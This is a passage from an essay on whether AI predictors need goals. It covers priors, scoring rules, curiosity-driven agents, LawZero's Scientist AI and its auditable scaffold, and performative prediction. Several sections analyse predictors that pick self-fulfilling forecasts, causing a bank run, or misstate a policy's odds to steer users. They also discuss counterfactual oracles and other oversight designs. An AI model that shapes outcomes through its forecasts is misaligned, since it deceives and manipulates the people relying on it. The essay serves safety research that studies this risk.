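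The choice of computer does limited damage, because each computer can run a program that imitates the other. If the longer of these two programs is 1,000 bits, the total log losses of the two predictors never differ by more than 1,000 bits, however long the sequence. But when a question has little data behind it, the choice of computer could determine the answer. The choice is more dangerous for an agent because, unlike a predictor, an agent influences which data it collects through its actions. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that a perverse choice of computer can make AIXI predict disaster if it departs from a fixed course. AIXI then follows that course for as long as it predicts tolerable results, and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

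Sterkenburg says philosophers generally accept that no prior is fully neutral, since every prior builds in assumptions that suit some possible worlds better than others. Bengio and colleagues still call their prior "epistemically neutral". The two claims are compatible if neutrality means only that the prior doesn't give a hypothesis more probability because of the effects of believing it. A preference for short descriptions is neutral in that sense, even though it is a substantial assumption about the world.

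Values can enter a prior more directly. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst expected loss is smallest, and proved that, under weak conditions, this is equivalent to Bayesian reasoning from the least favourable prior. Which prior is least favourable depends on the possible losses, so a person who fears poisoning and a person who fears wasting medicine would start from different beliefs about the same drug. Jeffrey objected that this treats nature as if it responded to human likes and dislikes. Designers who want a cautious guardrail should set a strict threshold, which users can inspect, rather than change the prior.

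### Kuhn's criteria

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought scientists faced choices like these whenever they compared theories. In a 1977 essay, he listed five standard criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Two scientists can accept all five and still disagree, because the criteria are vague and can conflict. In a passage Sterkenburg quotes, Kuhn says they function "not as rules, which determine choice, but as values, which influence it".

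Kuhn gives the example of the astronomical systems of Copernicus and Ptolemy. Predicting a planet's position took about as much labour in either system. But Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of its movements, while Ptolemy needed two. Copernicus's system was therefore simpler by one measure but not by the other.

A Bayesian predictor makes some of these choices precise. *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* uses Bayes's theorem to analyze Kuhn's additional factors. The theorem combines a theory's prior probability with how well the theory predicts the data. Accuracy and scope affect the fit with the data, and simplicity can affect the prior. Fruitfulness, the promise of new discoveries, fits less well because it is more a reason to work on a theory than to believe it. Making simplicity precise ensures that the predictor applies the same measure every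 time, but does not show that the measure is the right one.

Johnson argues that even simplicity can carry social values. Her example is a sleeping drug approved after trials that ignored differences between how men and women metabolise it, so women took doses that were too high. Treating the male body as standard made the theory simpler. Suppose a model with separate doses for men and women needs 20 extra bits, and each woman's record favours it by 0.05 bits. It would take 400 such records to offset the extra length. If the trials included 100 women, the simpler model would still be ahead by 15 bits, or a factor of about 33,000. A preference for simplicity that makes no reference to women would still have harmed them when combined with a decision about whom to study. A predictor that reported its uncertainty well could still indicate that it had little data on women.

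### Models that predict only what affects reward

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan, and engineers have tested whether that model should try to predict everything. Suppose a robot has to catch a ball in front of a tree. The leaves fill 10,000 pixels of the camera image and the ball fills 20. Predicting each leaf pixel better by 0.01 bits reduces the total error by 100 bits, while predicting each ball pixel better by one bit reduces it by only 20. A small model trained only for accuracy would learn to predict the leaves rather than the ball.

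Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem "objective mismatch" in 2020. In their experiments with simulated robots, models that predicted the next moment more accurately did not reliably lead to better control. That year, Christopher Grimm and colleagues proposed the principle of value equivalence. Two models are value equivalent if they lead to the same estimates of how good things will be, for a given set of policies (ways of behaving) and a given set of ways to value the results. A model that ignores the leaves can be value equivalent to a fully accurate model for a robot whose only goal is to get the ball.

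MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, uses a model that predicts only rewards, the value of positions and promising moves. It played chess and shogi as well as a predecessor that was given the rules, and played Go slightly better. But Jinke He and colleagues later found that MuZero's model was unreliable for evaluating policies unlike those in its training.

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, takes the broader approach. It learns to reconstruct its observations as well as to predict rewards. It did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and its performance depended mainly on the reconstruction signal. Neither approach has replaced the other. A goal helps determine what a limited model can ignore, while broad prediction provides knowledge useful for more than one goal.

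The theory of value equivalence gives some support to the pure predictor. As the set of policies and possible values grows, fewer models remain equivalent to the true model, until only the true model is left. A system that has to be useful for every goal can't safely ignore details such as leaves, because some goal might depend on them. A general predictor with limited capacity still has to rank errors, but it has less reason than a ball-catching robot to let one goal determine the ranking.

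### Values or conventions

One could say that the choice between scoring rules is only a convention, like driving on the left. Sterkenburg discusses a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The engineers cared about how many digits the network got wrong, but training needs a loss that changes smoothly as the network improves, so they used squared error. Sterkenburg says that truth and accuracy did not force this choice, and leaves open whether such practical reasons count as values. Some philosophers separate practical reasons from values, while others reply that they are no less troubling in a science that is supposed to be neutral.

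It also doesn't follow that moral or political values must fill every gap in the evidence. Sterkenburg points out that if nothing can finally justify our assumptions about the unobserved, moral values can't either. An engineer may design a network a certain way simply because they believe that nearby pixels tend to belong to the same shape. Eric Winsberg, another philosopher of science, likewise objects that Kuhn's "values" are not the kind at issue in debates about values in science.

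A better criterion is whether anyone has a reason to care which option is chosen. If a country switches from driving on the left to driving on the right, nobody need be worse off after the change. But replacing test A with test B helps the nurse's patients and harms the surgeon's. A designer who uses log loss out of habit still favours the nurse, so the choice has the effect of a value judgement even if nobody made one. The choice of computer in Solomonoff's method is closer to a pure convention the more data there is.

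A predictor with limited capacity therefore needs judgements about which errors or features matter, as well as epistemic standards. Its training has to give some errors more weight than others, whether by design, by habit or through the mix of examples. This doesn't require the predictor to have preferences over outcomes, a stake in them or moral commitments. A predictor trained on log loss uses test B because it saves more bits, and would use it in the same way if the fever were harmless or the patients were mice.

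Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements in their work. Designers of a predictor can do this fairly easily by publishing the scoring rule, the prior and the weight given to each subject, and by testing how much the predictor's answers change under different choices. A nurse and a surgeon who both used the predictor could then see whose decisions its training favoured.

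## Can a system choose what to investigate without goals?

The rule for scoring a system's predictions doesn't determine where the system should look for evidence. Any system with limited time has to choose which calculation to run next, which records to look up, whom to ask and what to test.

The amount of information a system would gain isn't enough to settle what it should investigate. Suppose a stranger in another city has just tossed a fair coin, and a new drug has an even chance of working. Learning either result would remove one bit of uncertainty. Nearly everyone would rather know about the drug, but the probabilities don't explain that preference because they are the same.

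### The value of information and of thinking

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, gave the standard explanation in 1966. The value of information is how much better one expects to do by choosing with it than by choosing without it. If y is a result that would arrive before the choice, and EU(a) is the expected utility of an act a, then

value of information = Σ P(y) · maxₐ EU(a | y) − maxₐ EU(a).

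Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working. Treating a patient with it is worth 10 if it works and −6 if it doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. Without further information, the doctor treats, because the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. A doctor who could first learn whether the drug works would treat only if it did, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The information is therefore worth 5 − 2 = 3. Learning the result of the stranger's coin flip is worth nothing to the doctor, because neither result would change the treatment.

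Relevant information can also be worthless. A test of the drug that is right 80 per cent of the time provides 0.28 bits and is worth 1.4, but one that is right 60 per cent of the time provides 0.03 bits and is worth nothing, because the doctor would treat the patient whatever the result. Even after a bad result, the drug still has a 0.4 chance of working, which makes treatment worth 0.4.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald extended the idea to thinking around 1990. A calculation can change which act looks best, even though it reveals nothing new about the world, but it takes time. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the choice minus the loss from the delay. Suppose a chess player gives one move a 0.60 chance of winning and another 0.55. Ten more seconds of analysis has a 20 per cent chance of raising the second estimate to 0.75, and otherwise lowers it to 0.50.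 The analysis improves the expected chance of winning by 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.03, so it is worth doing if losing ten seconds on the clock reduces that chance by less than 0.03.

Both definitions depend on the utility of outcomes, and the second also subtracts utility for the time used. Information would therefore have no value to an agent that was indifferent between all outcomes. But the utility in the formula can be a score for accuracy, so this does not prove that inquiry needs preferences. If the act is a forecast and its utility is minus the log loss, the value of information is the expected reduction in uncertainty.

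### Expected information gain

In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed that scientists choose experiments by what is now called expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about a question before the experiment minus the average uncertainty afterwards. If two theories are equally probable, and one gives a certain result a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1, the expected gain from testing for that result is 0.53 bits. If the two theories agree on the probability of every result, the expected gain is zero.

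Once someone has asked whether a drug works, a system can rule out checking a stranger's coin toss, because the result would give it no information about the drug. This calculation requires a question, but it doesn't require anyone to hope that the drug works. If the question is only "what is true?", learning how the coin landed counts for as much as learning whether the drug works.

A defender of the pure predictor can reply that knowing about the drug helps answer many other questions. Suppose the drug helps either 90 per cent of patients or 10 per cent, and the two rates are equally likely. The best forecast for any patient is then 0.5, with a log loss of one bit. Knowing the true rate cuts the expected loss to 0.47 bits. If 1,000 doctors each ask about one patient today, knowing the rate reduces the total expected loss by 531 bits.

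This is a good reply, but the saving depends on which questions are asked, by whom and when. If one doctor treats the same 1,000 patients in turn and sees each result, knowing the rate at the start saves at most one bit in total, because the first few results would reveal it anyway. So a purely epistemic measure can favour the drug over the coin, but only relative to some expected mix of questions.

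### Curiosity, static and learning progress

An artificial agent can also explore without a question to answer. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for going where their predictions fail. Deepak Pathak and colleagues built a well-known version in 2017 that learned to get through about 30 per cent of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game.

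An agent with this kind of curiosity seeks prediction error, so it will get stuck on random noise. Suppose a television shows one of eight equally likely patterns every second. The best possible forecast gives each pattern a probability of 1/8 and has a log loss of three bits each time, however long the agent watches. A new corridor is also surprising at first, but it becomes predictable as the agent learns it, so the agent will eventually leave it for the television.

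Pathak's agent ignored anything its own actions didn't affect, such as leaves blowing in the wind. This method fails when the agent can control the distraction. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let a curious agent change the channel, which greatly slowed its progress through the maze.

Schmidhuber's later remedy was to reward the fall in error instead of the error itself. The table compares the two rewards on an agent's third visit to each place.

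| Place | Loss on three visits (bits) | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New corridor | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Television static | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |

An agent that seeks learning progress leaves the static because it learns nothing there, and leaves the corridor once it has nothing left to learn there. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues used this rule in a robot dog on a play mat, and the dog moved on from simple movements to objects it could bite or bash.

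Learning progress has two weaknesses as a guide to what to investigate. A coded message looks like static until someone breaks the code, so an agent that judges by recent progress may give up just before a breakthrough. Learning progress also doesn't distinguish important knowledge from trivia, so an agent could make steady progress for months by memorising the telephone directory of a distant city.

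### Is reducing error a goal?

A weather program in training can't change the past records it has to fit, but a curious robot can choose what it observes. It enters a corridor because it expects to learn something there, which makes it an agent with a preference over outcomes, even though the outcome is a state of its own knowledge.

A preference for learning progress is narrow, but it can still cause harm. For example, it gives a robot a reason to smash a vase to find out how the pieces fall. Designers can limit the aim by giving the system one question at a time and a fixed budget, so that it looks for evidence on that question and then stops. The system still pursues a goal, but the user supplies it, and it ends when the question is answered.

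To choose what to investigate, a system needs an epistemic standard for what makes one state of knowledge better than another, and a judgement about which questions, errors or features matter. If it acts on these on its own initiative, it also has a preference over outcomes, even if only for knowing more.

### Sutton's case for a goal

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. He cited John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Sutton replied that this is "not a substantive goal", because a system doesn't influence tokens by predicting them.

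LawZero's researchers would agree with Sutton that a language model has no goal, but they would not call this a defect. Sutton does, because without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say, so the system has nothing to learn from while it is in use. A language model learns what a person would say, but if a conversation takes an unexpected turn, the model's parameters stay the same. Sutton also thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so an assistant, for example, has to learn its particular client's habits on the job.

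The point about learning on the job is strong. A predictor trained on a fixed dataset can use new observations as context for a question, but they can't change its settings until another training run. The point about right and wrong, however, applies to choosing what to say, not to forecasting. Sutton himself told Patel that someone who predicts what will happen and then sees what happens has a ground truth to learn from.

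Sutton's own design for an agent supports the same distinction. The agent has a policy for choosing actions, a value function for estimating how well things are going, a perception component, and a model of what follows from each action. It learns the model mainly from what it observes, and reward is only a small part of what the model has to predict. So even in Sutton's design, most knowledge of the world comes from prediction, and the goal determines how the agent uses it.

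The system doesn't have to choose its own goal. Sutton calls the reward function "arbitrary". In chess it is winning, and for a squirrel it may be getting nuts. He would add a reward for understanding one's surroundings better, a form of curiosity. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* said that McCarthy's definition allows for an intelligent servant, whose goals are someone else's. Another commenter argued that a system that only minimises prediction error still learns powerful abstractions, because it has to compress its data. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain how the system would choose its data.

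In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel replied that learning from human text and learning from reward work together. Models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad learned from whether their answers were right, but Patel thinks they could not have learned this way from scratch. Imitating people had first made some of their early attempts good enough to reward.

### Goals that people supply

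In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, describe how people could supply the goals. A user might ask an agent to help them get fitter, and the agent would build a reward from measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), the agent would add or remove measurements as the user gave feedback.

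*Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton do not explain how the agent would choose which observations to use as rewards, or which to prioritize when they conflict. If the user walks more but sleeps less, the measurements alone don't determine whether the user is fitter. Somebody has to judge which features matter, and the agent has to get the user's preferences right.

People also make such choices for today's language models. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, who founded a company with Sutton, says human experts decide which artificial training data are worth generating. To teach a drone to navigate by echoes like a bat, engineers would have to work out which data would help. Javed wants agents to take over this work by learning from their own experience. But the engineers would still set the direction by wanting such a drone.

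Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a different argument for something like values in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He suggested that human emotions work as a value function, which estimates, long before a task ends, whether one is on the right track. A mathematician who has spent a thousand steps on an unpromising approach can learn from that without first failing at the whole problem. Sutskever also cited a brain-injured patient who had lost emotion and could hardly make decisions, but *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) points out that the injury may have harmed more than emotion.

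Sutskever is surely right that long searches need intermediate guidance, but the value function that provides it is itself a forecast. If a chess player's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when she captures a bishop, the rise shows that the capture was a good move. A system searching for a proof could similarly learn from records of past searches to estimate the probability that each approach will lead to one. The goal of finding a proof determines what the function forecasts, but the function can be accurate whether or not the system itself has that goal.

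### What the world-model theorem proves

If goals need forecasts, the two may always go together. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves one half of this by showing that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned an accurate model of its surroundings. The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, the odds never change, the agent can see the whole state, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success falls short of the best possible, and n is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle.

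The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and we want to know whether the agent has learned this. We ask it to press the button 100 times and give it two ways to succeed. If it starts by raising its left arm, the door must open at most k times; if it starts by raising its right arm, the door must open more than k times. A competent agent raises its right arm when k is 10 and its left arm when k is 50. If it switches arms when k is about 30, we can infer that it treats the probability as about 0.3.

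A less than perfect agent may choose wrongly when the two options are nearly equal, so the estimate P̂ can differ from the true probability P by up to

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. The exchange between beliefs and utilities isn't a problem here, because the experimenters know the goals and the agent's success depends on the real odds.

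Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. The models extracted from the agents became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment.

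The theorem implies that a system competent at achieving goals must have a model of the world, but not that a system with such a model must have goals. A model can forecast how often the door will open without determining whether anyone should press the button. In the proof, the experimenter supplies a new goal each time, so the agent must be able to pursue goals but needs no lasting goal of its own.

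The theorem also doesn't cover how an agent should gather evidence. In the experiments, the agents learned from records of random actions, which works well with only 20 states. Random actions would fail in a building where reaching the laboratory took 30 correct turns in a row and any mistake led back to the entrance. With two options at each turn, a random walker would need about a billion attempts.

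### LawZero's scaffold

Critics of the Scientist AI argue that a competitive system must run experiments, ask questions and use tools, and that this makes it an agent. Bengio and colleagues agree that something has to act, but they leave the acting to a scaffold, which is ordinary program code around the predictor that people can read and audit. They allow tool use only if it reduces error on the current query. The predictor receives the results only as context for its answer, and new documents go through contextualization first. If engineers train a component to choose tools, they should judge its choices by whether the predictions get closer to the ideal posterior, not by their effects on the world.

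Suppose a user asks whether a drug is safe with grapefruit juice. The scaffold could search a medical database, run a chemical simulation or answer at once. The predictor was trained partly on records of earlier tool use, so it can estimate what each step would probably reveal. The scaffold could then take the step with the largest expected information gain relative to the resources it uses, and stop when no step would gain enough to justify those resources. Designers would have to set how much accuracy justifies a given use of resources, as Russell and Wefald's theory requires.

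An information-seeking rule can go wrong if the tools affect the world. Suppose a user asks whether a shop will open tomorrow, and the scaffold can send email. Asking the owner would reduce the uncertainty, but so would persuading the owner to stay at home. A rule that counted only the remaining prediction error would rate the two messages equally, and a guardrail against serious harm might allow both. Limiting the scaffold to read-only tools would prevent this but would also rule out most experiments. Bengio and colleagues say that designing a full agent with tools is beyond the scope of their paper.

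It is unclear whether general intelligence belongs to the predictor or to the whole system. The predictor alone could pass a test that supplies the questions and the evidence, but only the whole system can pass one that also requires finding the evidence. Even then, if a simple loop works well with a good predictor and badly with a poor one, the skill lies mainly in the predictor, although the aim comes from the loop and its user. The generator complicates this because it is a trained component that, as Fornasiere and colleagues put it, "directs attention to relevant features of the world".

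### TasteVal

An experiment can separate the contributions of a system's parts by holding one part fixed and changing another. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for AI research. In eight research tasks, the model under test played a "Researcher" that designed experiments and interpreted the results but could not write code. A fixed "Coder", Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the experiments. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on a single processor. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task, and compared them with the best attempt at each task from a pool of 24 human experts.

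The main measure is how much less computing a model needs than the expert to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match an expert's score from 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

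The models' methods were less impressive than their scores. The best human researchers measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human solutions.

Jaffe and Sherburn also directly tested forecasting, a purely predictive skill that lets a researcher skip experiments whose results they can predict. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier runs. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that chance variation would allow.

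These results show that a machine can choose experiments well when people supply the problem and the measure of success, but not that a pure predictor could, because the leading models were also trained with rewards. The supplied measure seems to matter too. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Without it, the models built their own tests, based on guesses about what the hidden measure rewarded.

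### Choosing the question

TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. Hall and Myers (2026) studied this ability in political science in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* They had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Human and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which. The graders usually preferred the newest models' research designs to Snyder's, but mostly thought Snyder's studies would teach them more about an important question.

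This might mean that the models lack a sense of what matters, but the human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore wonder whether there is a standard for the models to meet. Anthropic built a test for AI safety research from cases on which experienced researchers agreed, but still estimated that other researchers would match its answers only 77 per cent of the time.

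One can treat choosing research questions as a forecasting task. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and scored their proposals by how closely they matched what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. A better predictor might close that gap without having any research interests of its own.

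Even a perfect forecast of what researchers will investigate would only reproduce their existing priorities. If they neglected a disease because its victims were poor, the forecast would include little research on it. Choosing to study that disease anyway requires someone to want those patients to have a treatment, and that preference can come from the people who use the predictor.

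## What a predictor should say when its forecast changes the outcome

A forecast of what researchers will study next year could change what they study, if enough of them read it. Forecasts of elections, share prices and traffic can also change the outcomes they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Their example is a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default even more likely.

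Unlike a weather forecast, a performative prediction affects the outcome it predicts, so the right answer depends on which answer the forecaster gives. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still right after people have reacted to it, and a question may have several self-consistent forecasts or none.

### Two correct forecasts of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's estimate of the chance that a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money this week. If the estimate is below 60 per cent, most customers stay calm and the chance of a run is 30 per cent. If it is 60 per cent or more, they panic and the chance is 99 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent would be wrong, because the chance would then be 30 per cent, but a forecast of either 30 or 99 per cent would be correct.

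Evidence about the bank cannot settle which forecast to announce, since each is accurate once announced. But the forecast of 30 per cent has an expected log loss of 0.88 bits and the forecast of 99 per cent has one of 0.08 bits, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. A predictor that chose its forecasts to score well would therefore announce 99 per cent and cause the run. The Brier score gives the same result. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that a self-consistent forecast that lies between two others never scores best under any strictly proper scoring rule.

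Choosing forecasts by their score can also make them wrong. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own version of the bank run, the chance of a run changes smoothly with the forecast, and 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all self-consistent. But the forecast with the lowest expected log loss is about 97 per cent, which produces a run about 94 per cent of the time. The exaggeration makes the forecast slightly inaccurate, but it also makes the run more likely and so easier to predict.

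Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes several ways engineers could build such a predictor by accident. Competition might favour the forecasters with the best records, or a model might learn to search for the answer with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might also start to influence outcomes once its answers can affect them. LawZero's requirement of consequence invariance forbids choosing predictors by their records in deployment, but it doesn't directly rule out the other two possibilities.

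### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

One remedy is to reward a system only when nobody sees its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle. On a small random share of occasions, called erasures, software hides the answer from everyone and scores it with a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. On all other occasions, the system shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. Its best policy is therefore to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

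If the chance of a bank run is 30 per cent when the newspaper prints no forecast, the oracle forecasts 30 per cent. That forecast is still right if printed, but in other cases publishing the forecast makes it wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company made 70 per cent of what it would have made without one, plus 60 per cent of the forecast profit. For a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden, but not when they were published. A forecast of 10.5 would have been self-consistent, because publishing it would have led to a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

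Critics of non-agentic predictors object that a system becomes less accurate when it ignores its own influence. People ask for forecasts so that they can act on them, and a system that assumes nobody will act leaves out something that can change the outcome. The critics are right about accuracy, but people sometimes need a forecast that makes this assumption. An engineer who asks whether a dam will fail wants to know the chance if nobody repairs it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that we want forecasts of future risks to be self-negating. If a forecast of 80 per cent leads to repairs and the dam holds, the forecast was useful, provided the engineer knew that it assumed no repairs.

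The counterfactual oracle also works only for questions whose answers software can check later, without anyone tampering with the check. If the question is whether a treatment will work, doctors have to try the treatment after an erasure, even though they haven't seen the forecast. They also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle. The first oracle might predict this, and would then forecast what happens when people read the second oracle's answer.

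### Changing the score

Other researchers keep the forecast public and change the scoring rule. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation when users can audit the forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable rule for yes-or-no questions can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designers like, provided the designers know a limit on how sharply the outcome responds to the forecast. No such limit exists in the newspaper example, where the chance of a run jumps from 30 to 99 per cent at a single point.

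These rules have serious drawbacks. Suppose the outcome's probability never moves by more than the forecast does, and the designers want errors of at most about one percentage point. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct then penalises a small error near two-thirds about 130,000 times as heavily as the same error near one-half. A predictor trained on it might forecast events with roughly even odds very poorly. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar defect, and that no proper scoring rule gives the guarantee for questions with three or more outcomes. Even where the rule works, it favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast, so the predictor still has an incentive to bring about one outcome over another.

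Hudson proposes asking two competing predictors what would happen under each action the user might take. Suppose policy A has a 50 per cent chance of success and policy B has 25 per cent. A single predictor scored on log loss has an expected loss of 1 bit if the user picks A but only 0.81 bits if the user picks B. It can therefore reduce its expected loss by claiming that A has only a 20 per cent chance of success, which leads the user to pick B. Hudson instead scores each predictor by how far it beats the other. Steering the user towards an easily predicted policy then helps both equally, so neither gains from it. The main proof assumes that both predictors have access to the true probabilities. In this design, the preference over outcomes comes openly from the user, who picks the policy they prefer.

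### Treating publication as an intervention

Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a predictor risks systematic error if it ignores its own influence. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat each published forecast as an intervention, a change made from outside, like giving a patient a drug. The predictor answers questions of the form "If the system published q, what would be the chance of a run?" It would answer 30 per cent if q were 20 or 50 per cent, and 99 per cent if q were 70 per cent. Each of these questions has a single right answer, so the predictor doesn't have to choose between futures.

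The scaffold then looks for values of q at which the predictor's answer equals q. It finds two, 30 and 99 per cent, and needs a rule for choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues require this rule to be explicit and audited. One rule they allow is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm. If the designers have listed bank runs as a harm, the system then publishes 30 per cent.

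This method relies on knowing how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published. A newspaper that has only printed figures below 40 per cent has no direct evidence that customers would panic at 60. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the training data, but customers may react differently when their savings are at risk.

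Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose a forecast of 50 per cent or more for a traffic jam sends drivers onto other roads and cuts the chance of a jam to 10 per cent, while any lower forecast leaves it at 90 per cent. The scaffold may then publish the forecast with the smallest error. That is 50 per cent, which is still wrong by 40 points. (If the outcome changed smoothly with the forecast, without a jump, at least one self-consistent forecast would exist.)

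A forecaster that chooses its forecasts at random can do better on average. If it announces 49 per cent on half the days and 51 per cent on the other half, jams will occur on about half of all days, much as the forecasts imply. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that learning algorithms can always find forecasts that match outcomes in this average sense. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing them could make them false. But Perdomo also shows that forecasts that match outcomes on average can still explain none of the variation in them, just as a driver who hears "about 50 per cent" every morning can't tell which days will have jams.

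### The forecast that commits least

In a footnote to their March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested a rule for choosing between self-consistent forecasts without considering their consequences. The system could pick the one that "commits the least about the future". For a yes-or-no question, this most naturally means the forecast closest to 50 per cent. In the newspaper example, the rule selects 30 per cent over 99 per cent, which avoids the panic.

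Now suppose the customers react less strongly, so that the two self-consistent forecasts are 30 and 50 per cent. The rule picks 50 per cent, so across a hundred separate banks in this position, it would cause about 20 more runs than publishing 30 per cent would. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, it picks 60 per cent even though 10 per cent is also self-consistent. The rule can also do harm when the likely outcome is good. If 50 and 99 per cent are both self-consistent forecasts of a vaccination campaign's chance of success, it picks 50 per cent and makes success much less likely.

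The rule's choice also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose the newspaper asks which day a run will start, and any run is equally likely to start on each of five days. Splitting the run into five outcomes adds more uncertainty to the forecast in which a run is nearly certain than to the one in which it has a 30 per cent chance. The first forecast now has an uncertainty of 2.38 bits and the second 1.58 bits, so the rule selects the one that causes the panic, although nothing about the bank or its customers has changed. Applying the rule therefore requires someone to judge which distinctions between outcomes matter.

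### Who is responsible for an indifferent rule

A rule that ignores outcomes still reflects a value judgement, even though it doesn't favour any outcome. A hospital that allocates a kidney by lottery has decided that the differences between the patients shouldn't count. Designers who adopt the least-committal rule have similarly decided to disregard the difference between a 30 per cent and a 50 per cent chance of a bank run. They may have a good reason, such as not wanting a small group of engineers to choose outcomes for everyone, but that reason is itself a moral or political judgement.

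Forecasters can usually defend an unwelcome forecast by saying that it was true, but that is not enough when another forecast would have been equally true. If the newspaper prints 99 per cent and the bank fails, the people who chose the rule and published the figure are responsible, because they could have published 30 per cent and been just as accurate.

They also can't avoid responsibility by leaving the choice to routine retraining. Companies commonly retrain their models on recent data, including data that earlier forecasts influenced. A newspaper whose model starts at 20 per cent would see runs at 30 per cent of banks, retrain the model to forecast 30 per cent and stay there. If the model started at 70 per cent, it would settle at 99 per cent. The starting figure therefore determines how many banks fail, even if nobody chose it for that reason. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in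 Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a wide class of learning algorithms converges to stable forecasts, which retraining would leave unchanged. In one example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining converges to the forecast that performs worst when each is judged on the outcomes it would produce.

If two different forecasts would each prove accurate once published, epistemic standards don't determine which one to publish. Someone must either prefer one outcome or decide to disregard the outcomes, but that can be the designer, the publisher or the user. The predictor only needs to estimate what would happen if each forecast were published.

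### How common such cases would have to be

Perdomo and colleagues call performativity "ubiquitous", and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says it occurs whenever a model makes predictions about people. This is reasonable for forecasts that people publish and act on, but too broad if taken literally, since a private guess about a stranger changes nothing.

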